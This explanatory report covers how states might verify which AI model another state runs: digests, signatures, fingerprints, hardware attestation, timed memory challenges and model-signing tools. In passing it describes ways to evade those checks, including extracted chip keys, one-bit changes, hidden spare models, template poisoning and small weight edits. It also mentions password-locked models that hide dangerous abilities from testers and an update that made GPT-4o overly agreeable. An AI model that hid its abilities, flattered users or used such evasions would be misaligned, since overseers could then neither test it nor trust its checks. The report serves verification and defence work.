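# Model fingerprints, cryptographic signatures and reference databases in international AI governance

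## What it means to identify an AI model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers and the software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Identifying a model means establishing which set of numbers somebody holds, or which set produced a particular answer. Developers do this when they suspect a competitor has copied their work, and people who download a model do it to check that the file arrived intact. Governments may come to need it for reasons closer to arms control. If two states agreed to run only tested models in their large data centres, each would want evidence that the models in the other's data centres were the ones that had passed the tests.

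*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks the Verifier. An international body could also do the checking, and under some agreements each state would play both roles. The Verifier would like to see the models, but the Prover does not want to hand them over because it has spent heavily on them and may use them for military or intelligence work. Satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre, but not which models it runs, and the same chips can run an approved model one day and a forbidden one the next. The Verifier therefore needs a small piece of evidence that identifies the model and that the Prover can safely release.

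No agreement of this kind exists, but the United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to one, have started talking. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that they had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After a summit that month, a White House fact sheet announced a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI,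 which the Trump administration prefers to call "SI" (super intelligence). No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither government has published terms for verifying which models the other runs. For now, researchers are doing the groundwork. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, examines how governance goals could become concrete claims that someone can check, and warns that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

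### Weights and what people do to them

Developers call the numbers in a model its weights. A language model splits its input text into short pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers, then multiplies those numbers by the weights and adds the results, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every possible next piece. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over an enormous number of examples to predict those examples better. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a 140-gigabyte file.

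Harack and colleagues divide a model's life into training, fine-tuning and inference, a division they describe as approximate. Inference is the use of a finished model and ordinarily does not change its weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It usually changes each weight only slightly, but it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. For example, it can teach a general model legal vocabulary or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

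Operators also change weights for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Memory on AI chips is expensive, so they often round each two-byte weight to a one-byte format. This shrinks the file by about half and leaves the model's answers similar but rarely identical. Some developers prune a model by removing weights that contribute little, or merge two models by averaging their weights. Each of these operations produces a derived model, a model made from another. Derived models cause much of the difficulty in identifying models, because each is a new file with most of an old model's abilities.

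### Digests, commitments and signatures

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used standard, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single word or a 140-gigabyte model. The same input always gives the same digest. For a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its digest, or to find two different inputs that share a digest.

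Similar inputs do not give similar digests. In the usual encoding of text, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The two digests differ in 125 of their 256 bits, about as many as expected for unrelated inputs.

A digest can therefore serve as a cryptographic commitment, a published value that binds a party to specific data without revealing the data. A Prover could publish the digest of a model's weights today and show the weights to an inspector in a secure facility next year. The inspector would hash the weights and compare the result with the published digest. If the Prover had swapped the model in the meantime, it could not feasibly make the new file match.

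Harack and colleagues add two refinements. A Verifier who worries about a weakness in one hash function can ask for digests from several. A Prover can also commit to many pieces of data at once, then let the Verifier choose a few to open. If 50 out of 1,000 committed records show a breach, a random draw of 60 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time, and the 940 records not drawn stay secret.

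The digest of an unpublished model reveals nothing about it, because nobody can guess the weights. But many models are free to download, and anyone can hash those. If a Prover publishes the bare digest of a downloadable model, any reader with a list of such digests can identify it. To prevent this, the Prover can append a long random number to the file before hashing it and keep the number secret until the inspection.

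A digest also doesn't show who published it, since anyone can compute one and post it under any name. A signature links the digest to a signer, who holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the digest. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature fits that digest, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. A valid signature proves that whoever held the key vouched for the digest, but not that they were right to or that they were the key's rightful holder. Hardware can also hold a private key and use it to sign a statement about the code or model it has loaded, which is called attestation.

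### One flipped bit

Suppose one weight in the 70-billion-weight file is 0.5, stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale of the number and seven for its precision. Flipping the last precision bit changes the weight to 0.50390625. In a layer that adds up 8,192 products of weights and inputs, this changes one product by about 0.8 percent and leaves the other 8,191 unchanged. The probabilities for the next piece of text barely move. The file's digest becomes a completely different string, but nearly every answer will be the same word for word. The exceptions will be cases where two continuations were already almost tied.

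Flipping another bit of the same weight, the highest of the eight that set its scale, changes the value from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the model may well produce gibberish from then on. The digest again changes completely, but no more than it did for the harmless flip. A Verifier who compares digests can tell that two files differ, but not whether the difference is trivial or ruinous.

### The word "fingerprint"

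Writers on AI use "fingerprint" for two things that behave in opposite ways when somebody makes the harmless flip.

In the main text of their report, Harack and colleagues describe a model fingerprint as a way to recognise a model once it exists. Ideally, it would attest to the specific model without revealing any of its data. They propose using a cryptographic commitment, or several in parallel. This gives an exact fingerprint, which shows that two copies are identical bit for bit and no longer matches if the model changes at all.

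A footnote to the same passage describes "a related but very different problem", which is to design a fingerprint that nobody can manipulate to make two nearly identical models look different. It cites research on statistical tests of whether two models are independent of each other. This kind of fingerprint is a resemblance fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or answers that stays similar after modification and so can link a copy to its source.

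The choice of fingerprint determines which rules a Verifier can enforce. Suppose an agreement identifies models by digest, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the agreement permits only models on an approved list, a cheat gains nothing by flipping a bit, because the altered file won't match the list, but if it prohibits certain models, a cheat can flip one bit to get a prohibited model past the check.

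A third use of the word "fingerprint" comes from intellectual property protection. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word's meaning changed. "Model fingerprinting" once meant only measuring features that a model already had, while training a hidden mark into a model was called watermarking. Researchers now often call those marks fingerprints too. The paper accepts the wider usage and distinguishes intrinsic fingerprints, which leave the model as it is, from invasive ones, which require altering it. A common invasive kind is the planted fingerprint, where the owner trains the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret question and later puts that question to a service that may be running a stolen copy.

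This research addresses theft and leaks. Xu and colleagues describe a case from January 2024, when an anonymous user posted an internal model of the French company Mistral online after an employee of one of its business partners had leaked it. An owner in Mistral's position controls the training and can plant a mark in advance. A Verifier lacks this control because the Prover trains the models, and a Prover who intends to cheat can train one without the mark.

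Xu and colleagues count robustness among the qualities of a good fingerprint, meaning that it should survive fine-tuning, pruning and merging. A cryptographic digest is not robust in this sense, because any change to the model file changes the digest. The same fragility makes it useful for checking that nobody has altered the file.

### Five questions

Suppose an operator takes an approved model and rounds it from two-byte to one-byte numbers before running it. Is it still the approved model? That runs together five questions, which need different evidence:

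1. Is this the same file?
2. Who vouches for it?
3. Does it derive from a known model?
4. Is it the model actually running?
5. Has anyone tested and approved it?

The rounded copy derives from the approved model, but it is a different file and no existing signature covers it. The data centre may or may not be running the copy, and whether the approval extends to it depends on the agreement's wording.

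Comparing digests shows whether two files are the same. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system for documenting a model's training in which this check is routine. A user uploads the file and the record made during training, and the system hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the record. Signatures protect the record itself against tampering. A match is about as strong as digital evidence gets, but a mismatch shows very little, as the two bit flips illustrate. The check also depends on someone hashing the real file, and if the Prover does that alone and reports the result, the Verifier is taking the Prover's word for it.

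The meaning of a signature depends on whose key produced it. A developer's signature shows that the developer vouched for a particular file. It gives no assurance about testing unless a testing body also signs. A missing signature shows even less, because a thief can discard a detached signature without changing the model's weights.

Neither tool can show whether one model was derived from another. In 2024 a team released Llama3-V, which it had derived without proper credit from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Xu and colleagues, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model after public scrutiny. Comparing the digests could have shown only that the two files were different.

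Evidence that two models are related can also be too coarse to identify a particular version. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) follows a model that appeared as Ox Alpha on August 20, 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Three days later, the evidence pointed to the GLM-5.3 line of the Chinese company Zhipu, in part because Ox Alpha split text into pieces the same way Zhipu's models do. The attribution was correct, but the model turned out to have an entirely new architecture, so the match in how it split text identified the family and could not have identified the version.

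A file that passes all these checks may still be unused on a disk while the chips run something else. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that cloud customers have no guarantee that the intended model produced the answers they receive. Customers cannot feasibly rerun a large model, and existing cryptographic proofs of the computation can add hundreds of seconds to each query for a model with billions of weights. A Verifier faces the same problem, with a rival state as the operator.

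Records establish whether anyone has tested and approved a model, and test reports usually refer to the model by name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) shows that the same name can refer to different versions of a model. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. OpenAI attaches a field to its answers to mark the configuration behind them. It calls this field a system fingerprint, a term easily confused with the model fingerprints discussed in this report. Ristea and Mavroudis gathered 69,600 observations of the field across six model names over two months. None of the six was stable enough to serve as a reference, including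 the dated versions that customers choose because they expect no changes.

They also state the requirement formally. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that an identifier i leads to under circumstances c, such as a date, a region or a type of account. The identifier is stable over a range of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. A safety claim is "bound" if it rests on a stable identifier that leads to an actual configuration. An unbound claim may have been true of the system tested, but nobody can later determine which system that was. Binding a claim does not guarantee that it is true, because the testing may have been poor.

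Ristea and Mavroudis use "configuration" to include the weights, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the filters that catch misuse, the inference settings and the software that serves the answers. A digest of the weights is a stable identifier, but it leaves out the rest of the configuration. If an operator switched off a misuse filter that was in place during the tests, the digest would still match. Negotiators who wanted to approve models by digest would therefore have to decide whether approval covers the weights however they are deployed, or only with the filters and instructions used in testing. In the second case, the Verifier would also have to check the filters and instructions.

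## The Oxford Martin proposal: matching the deployed model to the tested one

Harack and colleagues describe a way to show that the model running in a data centre is the one that passed its tests. A digest of the weights, taken when testing ends, goes into a declaration of what the data centre will run. The data centre's hardware then has to prove that the weights in its memory match the declaration. The method works only on governed hardware, meaning the chips and data centres that an agreement's checks cover.

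### From training plan to inference plan

The Prover first writes a training plan containing the data, the algorithms, the settings and either the starting weights or a checkable source for the random numbers that will produce them. Anyone who holds the plan could train nearly the same model, so the Prover will not want foreign inspectors to read it. Harack and colleagues propose that both states build and guard a neutral data centre, where software could check the plan against the agreement's rules and release only the result. The rules might forbid certain data, such as material useful for making biological weapons, or cap the amount of computation. In a version they call greenlighting, the training chips stay locked until the plan passes and a licensing system issues a signed licence for it.

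During training, the Prover keeps a transcript that includes the data, the settings and intermediate snapshots of the weights. The transcript can serve as evidence that this training produced this model. Harack and colleagues, building on work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, call this a proof of training. The Verifier can pick two neighbouring snapshots, repeat the training between them and see whether it turns the earlier weights into the later ones. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the Verifier would check a sample.

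The comparison between a repeated training run and the original needs some tolerance, because chips round as they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A repeated run tends to differ slightly from the original, and even a tiny difference changes the digest completely. Harack and colleagues think developers could in theory make training exactly repeatable, though perhaps not on the leading hardware of 2025. Without exact repeatability, a Verifier would have to check whether the two runs' results were close enough, and could use digests only from the finished weights onward.

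The finished weights go to the neutral data centre for evaluation. To stop the Prover from using or copying the model in the meantime, the training hardware can encrypt the weights with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side can read them alone. If the model passes, the Verifier hands over its key and the Prover unlocks its own copy, without the Verifier ever seeing the weights. This also gives the Prover, who has paid for the training, a strong reason to resolve any doubts quickly.

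A model can pass the tests and still have a dangerous ability. A developer can train it to perform badly on a dangerous task unless the question includes a secret password, and Harack and colleagues warn that testers may find no trace of the hidden ability. The digest would still reliably identify the model, even though nobody had tested its most important ability.

After testing a model, the facility hashes the model's weights. The Prover enters that digest in an inference plan, a declaration of how it will deploy the model. A full plan contains everything needed to reproduce the model's answers. Besides the digest and the weights, it can list the chips, the permitted subjects, limits on the computation spent on each answer and rules for different kinds of user. Negotiators worried that an operator might switch off a misuse filter could therefore approve a whole plan and not just the weights.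 A minimal plan would contain only a digest and a list of chips. Harack and colleagues think that could be enough for a simple rule, such as allowing only models with compliant training to answer questions. A stricter agreement could bar governed chips from running any model with an unknown digest.

Suppose the plan names 512 chips and a digest beginning 7c1e. If the chips report 7c1e, and the Verifier has reason to trust the report, the weights are bit for bit the ones that passed the tests. If they report 9ab0, the Prover has loaded something else, though perhaps only a rounded copy of the approved model. An honest Prover would therefore round the weights before the tests. The two sides would also have to agree on how to hash a model that is too big for one chip, since each chip would hold only a slice. Harack and colleagues expect most checks to work on pods, which are groups of dozens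 or hundreds of chips. The plan could instead record a digest for every slice, but that would tie the approval to one way of dividing the model.

### Attestation and the key inside the chip

The digest has to come from the hardware in a form that the Prover can't forge, and the existing technique for this is remote attestation. The chip's maker puts a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. As the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads. The Verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the resulting digests, so the Prover can't replay an old answer. If the approved software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed answer can include their digest. The Verifier doesn't need to visit the machine or know where it is, which matters to armed forces that keep the locations of their data centres secret.

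Confidential computing builds on attestation and shields a remote user's code, data and results from everyone else, including the machine's operator. In the neutral data centre, it would let the Verifier run secret tests on secret weights. Both sides could first review the shared code, then use attestation to confirm that the machine was running only that code.

The scheme depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could install it on an ordinary computer and sign whatever digest the Verifier expected, while the chip ran a forbidden model. Researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, and a rival state could spend far more than they did.

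Harack and colleagues suggest extra protection for the keys. Inspectors could be present when technicians install the chips. The Verifier could also send each chip a cryptographic ping every few seconds, which would leave the Prover little time to open a chip unnoticed. But AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops responding may just have failed, and a Prover who already has a copy of the key can respond to pings from anywhere.

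In the other approach, which does not rely on the AI chip, networking devices at the boundary of each pod would make cryptographic commitments to all the data passing through, including the weights on their way into memory. The Prover could later open those commitments in the neutral data centre to show which weights entered the pod. The devices could use older, simpler chips that both states can inspect or manufacture together, whereas nobody knows how to examine the tens of billions of transistors in a leading AI chip without destroying it. An agreement could use both approaches in parallel, so that a cheating Prover would have to defeat both.

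### The timed memory challenge

Harack and colleagues also look for a test that would work even if the Prover had extracted the keys. The Verifier would pose a problem that a chip can solve within a set time only if the declared model is already in its memory. They suggest a limit of about 50 milliseconds.

The reasoning rests on how long it takes to load a model into the chips' memory. Suppose the declared model's weights fill 1 terabyte and the fastest route from storage to that memory carries 50 gigabytes per second. Loading the model then takes 1,000/50 = 20 seconds. A Prover who was running a different model when the challenge arrived, and had to reload the declared one to answer, would take 400 times as long as the 50-millisecond deadline allows.

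The margin depends on the number of links and the size of the model. With eight such links in parallel, loading would take 2.5 seconds and only 20 gigabytes would load in 50 milliseconds, so the Prover would still be far too slow. But a 2-gigabyte model would load over a single link in 40 milliseconds, and a cheating Prover might have time to answer.

A Prover could also run a forbidden model for a while and reload the approved one before the next challenge. Random challenge times make this risky. If challenges average one every ten minutes, the chance that none arrives during a given hour is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent.

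A Prover can't fetch a whole large model on demand. Whether it needs the whole model to answer depends on the problem the Verifier poses, whose design Harack and colleagues leave to future work. If the Verifier asked for the sum of all the weights in a few randomly chosen layers, the Prover could compute every layer's sum in advance, keep a short table of answers and use the memory for something else. A good challenge has to combine a fresh random number with the weights in a way that forces the chip to reread the weights each time.

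The challenge also has to read enough of the weights. If chips can't process the whole model in 50 milliseconds, Harack and colleagues suggest using a random portion of the weights, but then a cheat only has to fetch that portion. If the challenge read 1,000 blocks of one megabyte each, the link in the example would deliver them all in 20 milliseconds and leave 30 for the calculation. The link could deliver 2.5 gigabytes in the full 50 milliseconds, so the portion must be larger than that. If the cheat kept 90 percent of the approved model in memory, the portion would have to exceed 25 gigabytes, because only a tenth of it would need to be fetched.

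Bigger challenges take more time away from the chips' normal work, which Harack and colleagues want to interrupt as little as possible. A designer could build the challenge from the model's own arithmetic, which AI chips do very fast. But machines can round differently, so the Verifier would have to accept approximate answers, and a copy of the model compressed to half the size might then pass.

The Prover might instead pass the problem to another machine that does hold the model. Harack and colleagues would challenge all the declared chips at once, so that none could do another's work. An undeclared machine could still help, even from another city, because a signal in optical fibre covers about 10,000 kilometres in 50 milliseconds. It would have to be closer if the calculation itself used up nearly all the time allowed. Cheating this way would also be expensive, because the Prover would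 have to keep hidden chips at least as powerful as the declared ones loaded with the model and ready to run.

The Verifier doesn't need the weights to send a challenge, because a copy of the model in the neutral data centre can compute the correct answers later, in batches. The Verifier generates each challenge just before sending it and doesn't know the answer, so a Prover who was reading all the Verifier's messages would gain nothing. Harack and colleagues want researchers to develop the challenge in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a way to beat it.

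Monfared and colleagues have built a related test on real graphics chips. They place a large block of random data in the chip's memory, wait a random time of up to two minutes, then send random numbers that the chip must hash together with the block. The hash function reads the block in an order that depends on its earlier results, so the chip can't fetch the pieces ahead of time. If the block has moved to the host computer's memory, the slower link delays the answer by roughly S/B, the quantity from the example above. The test shows whether the block is still in the chip's memory, but it doesn't identify the model the chip has loaded, and Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Random data is also easier to test for than model weights because it can't be compressed. Trained weights contain patterns, so a test for them would have to rule out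 a cheat that stores them in less space.

Finding the approved model in memory doesn't show that it is the model answering users' questions. With enough spare memory, the Prover could keep a forbidden model next to the approved one and pass every challenge. Planted blocks of random data could fill some of that memory, but not all of it, because a model needs working memory for the conversations it is handling.

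### A ledger of every model loaded

Each timed challenge checks a single moment, so Harack and colleagues propose a ledger to provide a continuous history. Each time a model entered memory, the hardware would record the model's digest and the time in storage that keeps its contents when the power is off. An inspector could read the ledger on site, or request it through remote attestation, and compare every entry with the approved digests, so a single visit could cover months of operation.

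A forbidden entry in the ledger would be strong evidence of a breach, but a ledger without one is only as reliable as the hardware that wrote it. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could secure the ledger without the private key that attestation uses. As an alternative, they mention a neutral system that would send timed challenges so often that the Prover could not run any other model at scale between them.

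A ledger that records only the loading of weights would also miss later changes. Some models keep learning while in use, and an operator can fine-tune weights that are already in memory. The ledger would still show the approved digest, even though the weights in use had changed. To detect these changes, the hardware would have to hash the weights again at intervals or record every operation that writes to them.

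### How much of this exists

The scheme mixes everyday technology with devices that nobody has built. This is roughly where the parts stood when Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025:

| Part | Status in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Digests and signatures | In everyday use across the internet |
| Remote attestation and confidential computing on AI chips | Available in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations |
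| Networking devices that commit to all traffic | Mature ingredients, but no complete system |
| Neutral data centre | Not built; feasibility and timetable unclear |
| Licences tied to one training or inference plan | Speculative |
| Timed memory challenge | A list of requirements without a design |
| Loading ledger | A sketch |

The Oxford Martin proposal estimates that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort.

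Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already assessed the core of the idea, which they call "proof of same model for training, evaluation, and deployment". Software in a protected part of the machine would hash the weights and the code that runs them during evaluation, and the Verifier would compare the result with hashes from training and deployment. They rated the feasibility as medium and estimated it would take one to four years. They thought the technology was very close to ready and the problem solved in principle, but did not know whether existing chips would suffice or manufacturers would have to make new ones. Their report is dated November 2024, so the estimate runs from late 2025 to late 2028.

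The proposed hash covers the code as well as the weights, so a Verifier would notice if the Prover altered the code after the tests, but would also see a mismatch after every routine software fix. With separate hashes for the weights and the code, the Verifier could tell which had changed. To link the deployed model to its training, Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning parts of the training and comparing the hash at the end with the hash of the deployed weights. This works only if the rerun reproduces the training bit for bit, which requires solving the problem of rounding noise.

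The proposal also covers legitimate changes to models, since developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A tamper-proof history of changes could show that the released model is the tested one with only a few alterations, and an agreement could limit how much a model may change before it must be tested again. That limit is hard to choose because even slight fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal.

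Where the technology isn't ready, Scher and Thiergart would have international inspectors watch the developers carry out the tests. However, inspectors who see enough to be sure that the right model is being tested may also see things that the Prover wants to keep secret.

### Models inside weapons and other devices

Harack and colleagues treat autonomous weapons as the hardest case for verification, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it. A military drone moves and may operate without a network connection, whereas a data centre stays in one place, usually has a permanent connection and can receive inspectors repeatedly.

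An earlier brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), proposed a way for a state to show that no AI controls certain functions of a machine, such as firing a weapon. Inspectors would read the code for those functions and trace where their commands come from, without needing to see the rest of the software, including any AI. They would then hash the inspected code, keep the digest and hash the code again on a later visit to see whether it had changed.

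Because the digest could cover only the inspected part, the owner could update the drone's navigation AI as often as it liked without causing a mismatch. But inspectors would never learn which AI is on board. They could also miss a workaround that Harack and colleagues describe, in which an automated system elsewhere sends the order to fire.

Mittelsteadt also imagined an onboard device that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result. The device would need protection too, since a rigged one could keep broadcasting the original hash after the code had changed. Another suggestion was a sensor that learns the electromagnetic emissions of a machine running its approved code and reports unfamiliar patterns. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a nearly identical method detected injected malware more than 99 percent of the time. Harack and colleagues consider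 using this method on AI weapons very speculative, especially if a state is trying to fool the sensor.

If an agreement sets rules for the AI itself, the Verifier has to know which model is inside the weapon. The model could go through the same tests as one meant for a data centre before technicians install it in the weapon, but the owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. An enemy could also capture the weapon with the weights inside it, for example by recovering a crashed drone, without the break-in needed to steal weights from a data centre.

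Harack and colleagues' least speculative answer uses encryption to protect the model from theft and a digest to detect tampering. In a facility that both sides trust, technicians would load the tested model and confirm its digest. The weapon would then encrypt the weights with its own key. Because encryption changes the file, the facility would record a new digest of the encrypted weights. Inspectors could later check the weapon's memory against that digest, perhaps even in wreckage, without being able to read the model.

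The key might come from a physical unclonable function, a component whose tiny irregularities generate a number that nobody can feasibly copy. If the component encloses the chip, opening the enclosure disturbs the irregularities and destroys the key. Harack and colleagues knew of no existing hardware or facility for this and guessed that building them might take several years.

Even if the method worked, inspectors would discover an unauthorised update only when they next had access to the weapon. A weapon in the field can't answer timed challenges without a radio link, which an enemy could jam or trace. Every legitimate update would also require another trip to the facility to record a new digest.

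A more drastic design would prevent all updates. After installing the model, technicians would blow fuses inside the enclosure so that the device could never accept another one. The owner would then be unable to fix faults in the model or adapt it to new enemy tactics, which would be hard to accept for armed forces that often update their software. The enclosure would also have to be sensitive enough to register tampering but tough enough to survive vibration, heat and hard landings. If ordinary use deformed it, the key would be lost and the weapon would stop working.

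## Signed model files: Sigstore, OpenSSF and NVIDIA

Digests and signatures are the most mature part of the Oxford Martin scheme. Companies already use them on models for a commercial purpose, to detect tampering. A model passes through several parties between its developer and its users, and any of them could swap it or plant a backdoor. The best-known signing tool comes from Sigstore, an open-source project that offers free software signing. The tool stores signatures in a format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published in June 2025.

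### From a folder of files to one signature

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, which may fill several files, along with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover the whole folder. The signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It saves the manifest and signature together in a small separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

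Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if publishers signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together. To check a model, the user's software confirms the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. Red Hat demonstrates this on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. The check succeeds at first, then fails after the user deletes the configuration file, although a digest of the weights alone would still match.

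A signature protects only what the manifest lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the standard text that software wraps around a user's question before passing it to the model. Many publishers sign only the weights, so an attacker can change the template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would block the attack, but open model sites rarely do this. If an agreement approved a model only with particular filters and instructions, the manifest would have to list those too.

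*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. It also recommends checking the signature just before the weights are loaded into memory, because the model could be altered after an earlier check.

### Keys, names and the public log

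The OpenSSF format lets publishers sign with a bare key, with a certificate from their own organisation or through Sigstore. Publishers who use Sigstore don't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure. The developer, or the automated system that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the certificate go into a public log. Users can check the model long after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

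A company can also watch the log for signatures made in its name, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to pass off a fake release as official. But the log doesn't record where copies go. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two download sites, the signatures are identical, so nobody can tell which site supplied a given copy. A Verifier reading such a log would learn that a model exists and who signed it, but not which data centres hold it.

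NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company signs each model just before publication, and users check the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate. One signed entry is a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released.

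NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models. Anyone who took over that service might be able to replace both, so two states would want to exchange their public keys by a separate route, perhaps in person.

In a prototype, Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, signs each model in the uploader's name during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents this as a way to make signing effortless. Because the site does the signing, the signature is only as reliable as Kaggle's check of the uploader's identity.

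The practice of signing models has spread faster than the practice of checking their signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the servers that download and run models still don't check signatures automatically, so someone has to set up the check by hand.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a manifest proves only that whoever held the key vouched for those exact files. CoSAI's paper puts every signed statement in the form of a claim "as attested by identity A". The claim can concern the files themselves, the process that produced them, or some property of the model such as a test score. The paper also sets out three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing:

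| Level | What the producer signs | What a checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | Whether the files are the ones the producer signed |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the models and data behind it as well | Which sources the producer named |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Detailed records of training, tests and compliance | What the producer claims about them, in a form that software can compare with rules |

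NVIDIA's signatures, as the company describes them, are at the first level. An agreement that required signed evidence of testing would need the third. Even at that level, the evidence is only the signer's claim, because a developer can sign a report of a test that never took place. The signature stops other people from altering the report and makes it hard for the signer to disown. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

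CoSAI says that users can stop trusting a signer who makes false claims. That is a reasonable threat against a company whose customers can go elsewhere, but a Verifier has no other source of statements about its rival's models. By the time it discovers a lie, the forbidden model may have been running for months. The Verifier would therefore want its own experts to take part in the tests, in addition to a signature from the testing body.

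Nor does a signature show which model is running, which is why the Oxford Martin scheme adds attestation and timed challenges.

### One model in a new number format

People often sign different bytes from the ones they run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies models that volunteers and companies shrink to fit on ordinary computers, often to around four bits per weight. One of them is a four-bit version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which a third party converted and published.

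Converting a model changes its weights file, so a signature on the original no longer applies. The converter can sign the new file, but that shows only who made it. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor, and the signature would still be valid. Verifying the conversion would also require a signed statement that the new file was converted from the original, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the conversion and compare digests.

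Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the conversion on an Apple computer, using the publisher's two-byte weights and disclosed settings. Only 140 of the model's 335 tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its layers, came out identical to the published ones. One reason was that they couldn't tell from the format's label how many bits the publisher had given each tensor. With the correct recipe, 193 matched.

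The remaining mismatches came from rounding. A chip can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, or in two operations and round twice. The conversion program tries several scales for each small group of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales give nearly equal errors, the extra rounding can change which one the program keeps, and therefore the stored numbers. After Liu and Tsai turned off the one-step calculation, all 335 tensors matched.

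They had also used the publisher's calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. When they recomputed the file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 percent, but these differences changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A signed claim about a conversion therefore has to include a digest of the calibration file, and the publisher has to supply the file.

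Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of converted models, and none recorded all the settings needed to reproduce its files. A checker could guess the missing settings in some cases, and Liu and Tsai found at least three files that could be reproduced this way. For new models, the remedy is to turn off the one-step calculation. Doing so made a test model about 0.06 percent worse at predicting text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

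A Verifier that accepts a file merely close to the expected one can miss changes that affect the model's output. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the weights for a single word, keeping each below the threshold of their statistical check, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If a cheat alters m of a file's N blocks and the Verifier recomputes k of them, the chance of missing every altered block is roughly e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks in this format. If 100 blocks are altered, the Verifier must recompute about 810,000 blocks to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one block is altered, it must recompute 95 percent of the file to have the same chance.

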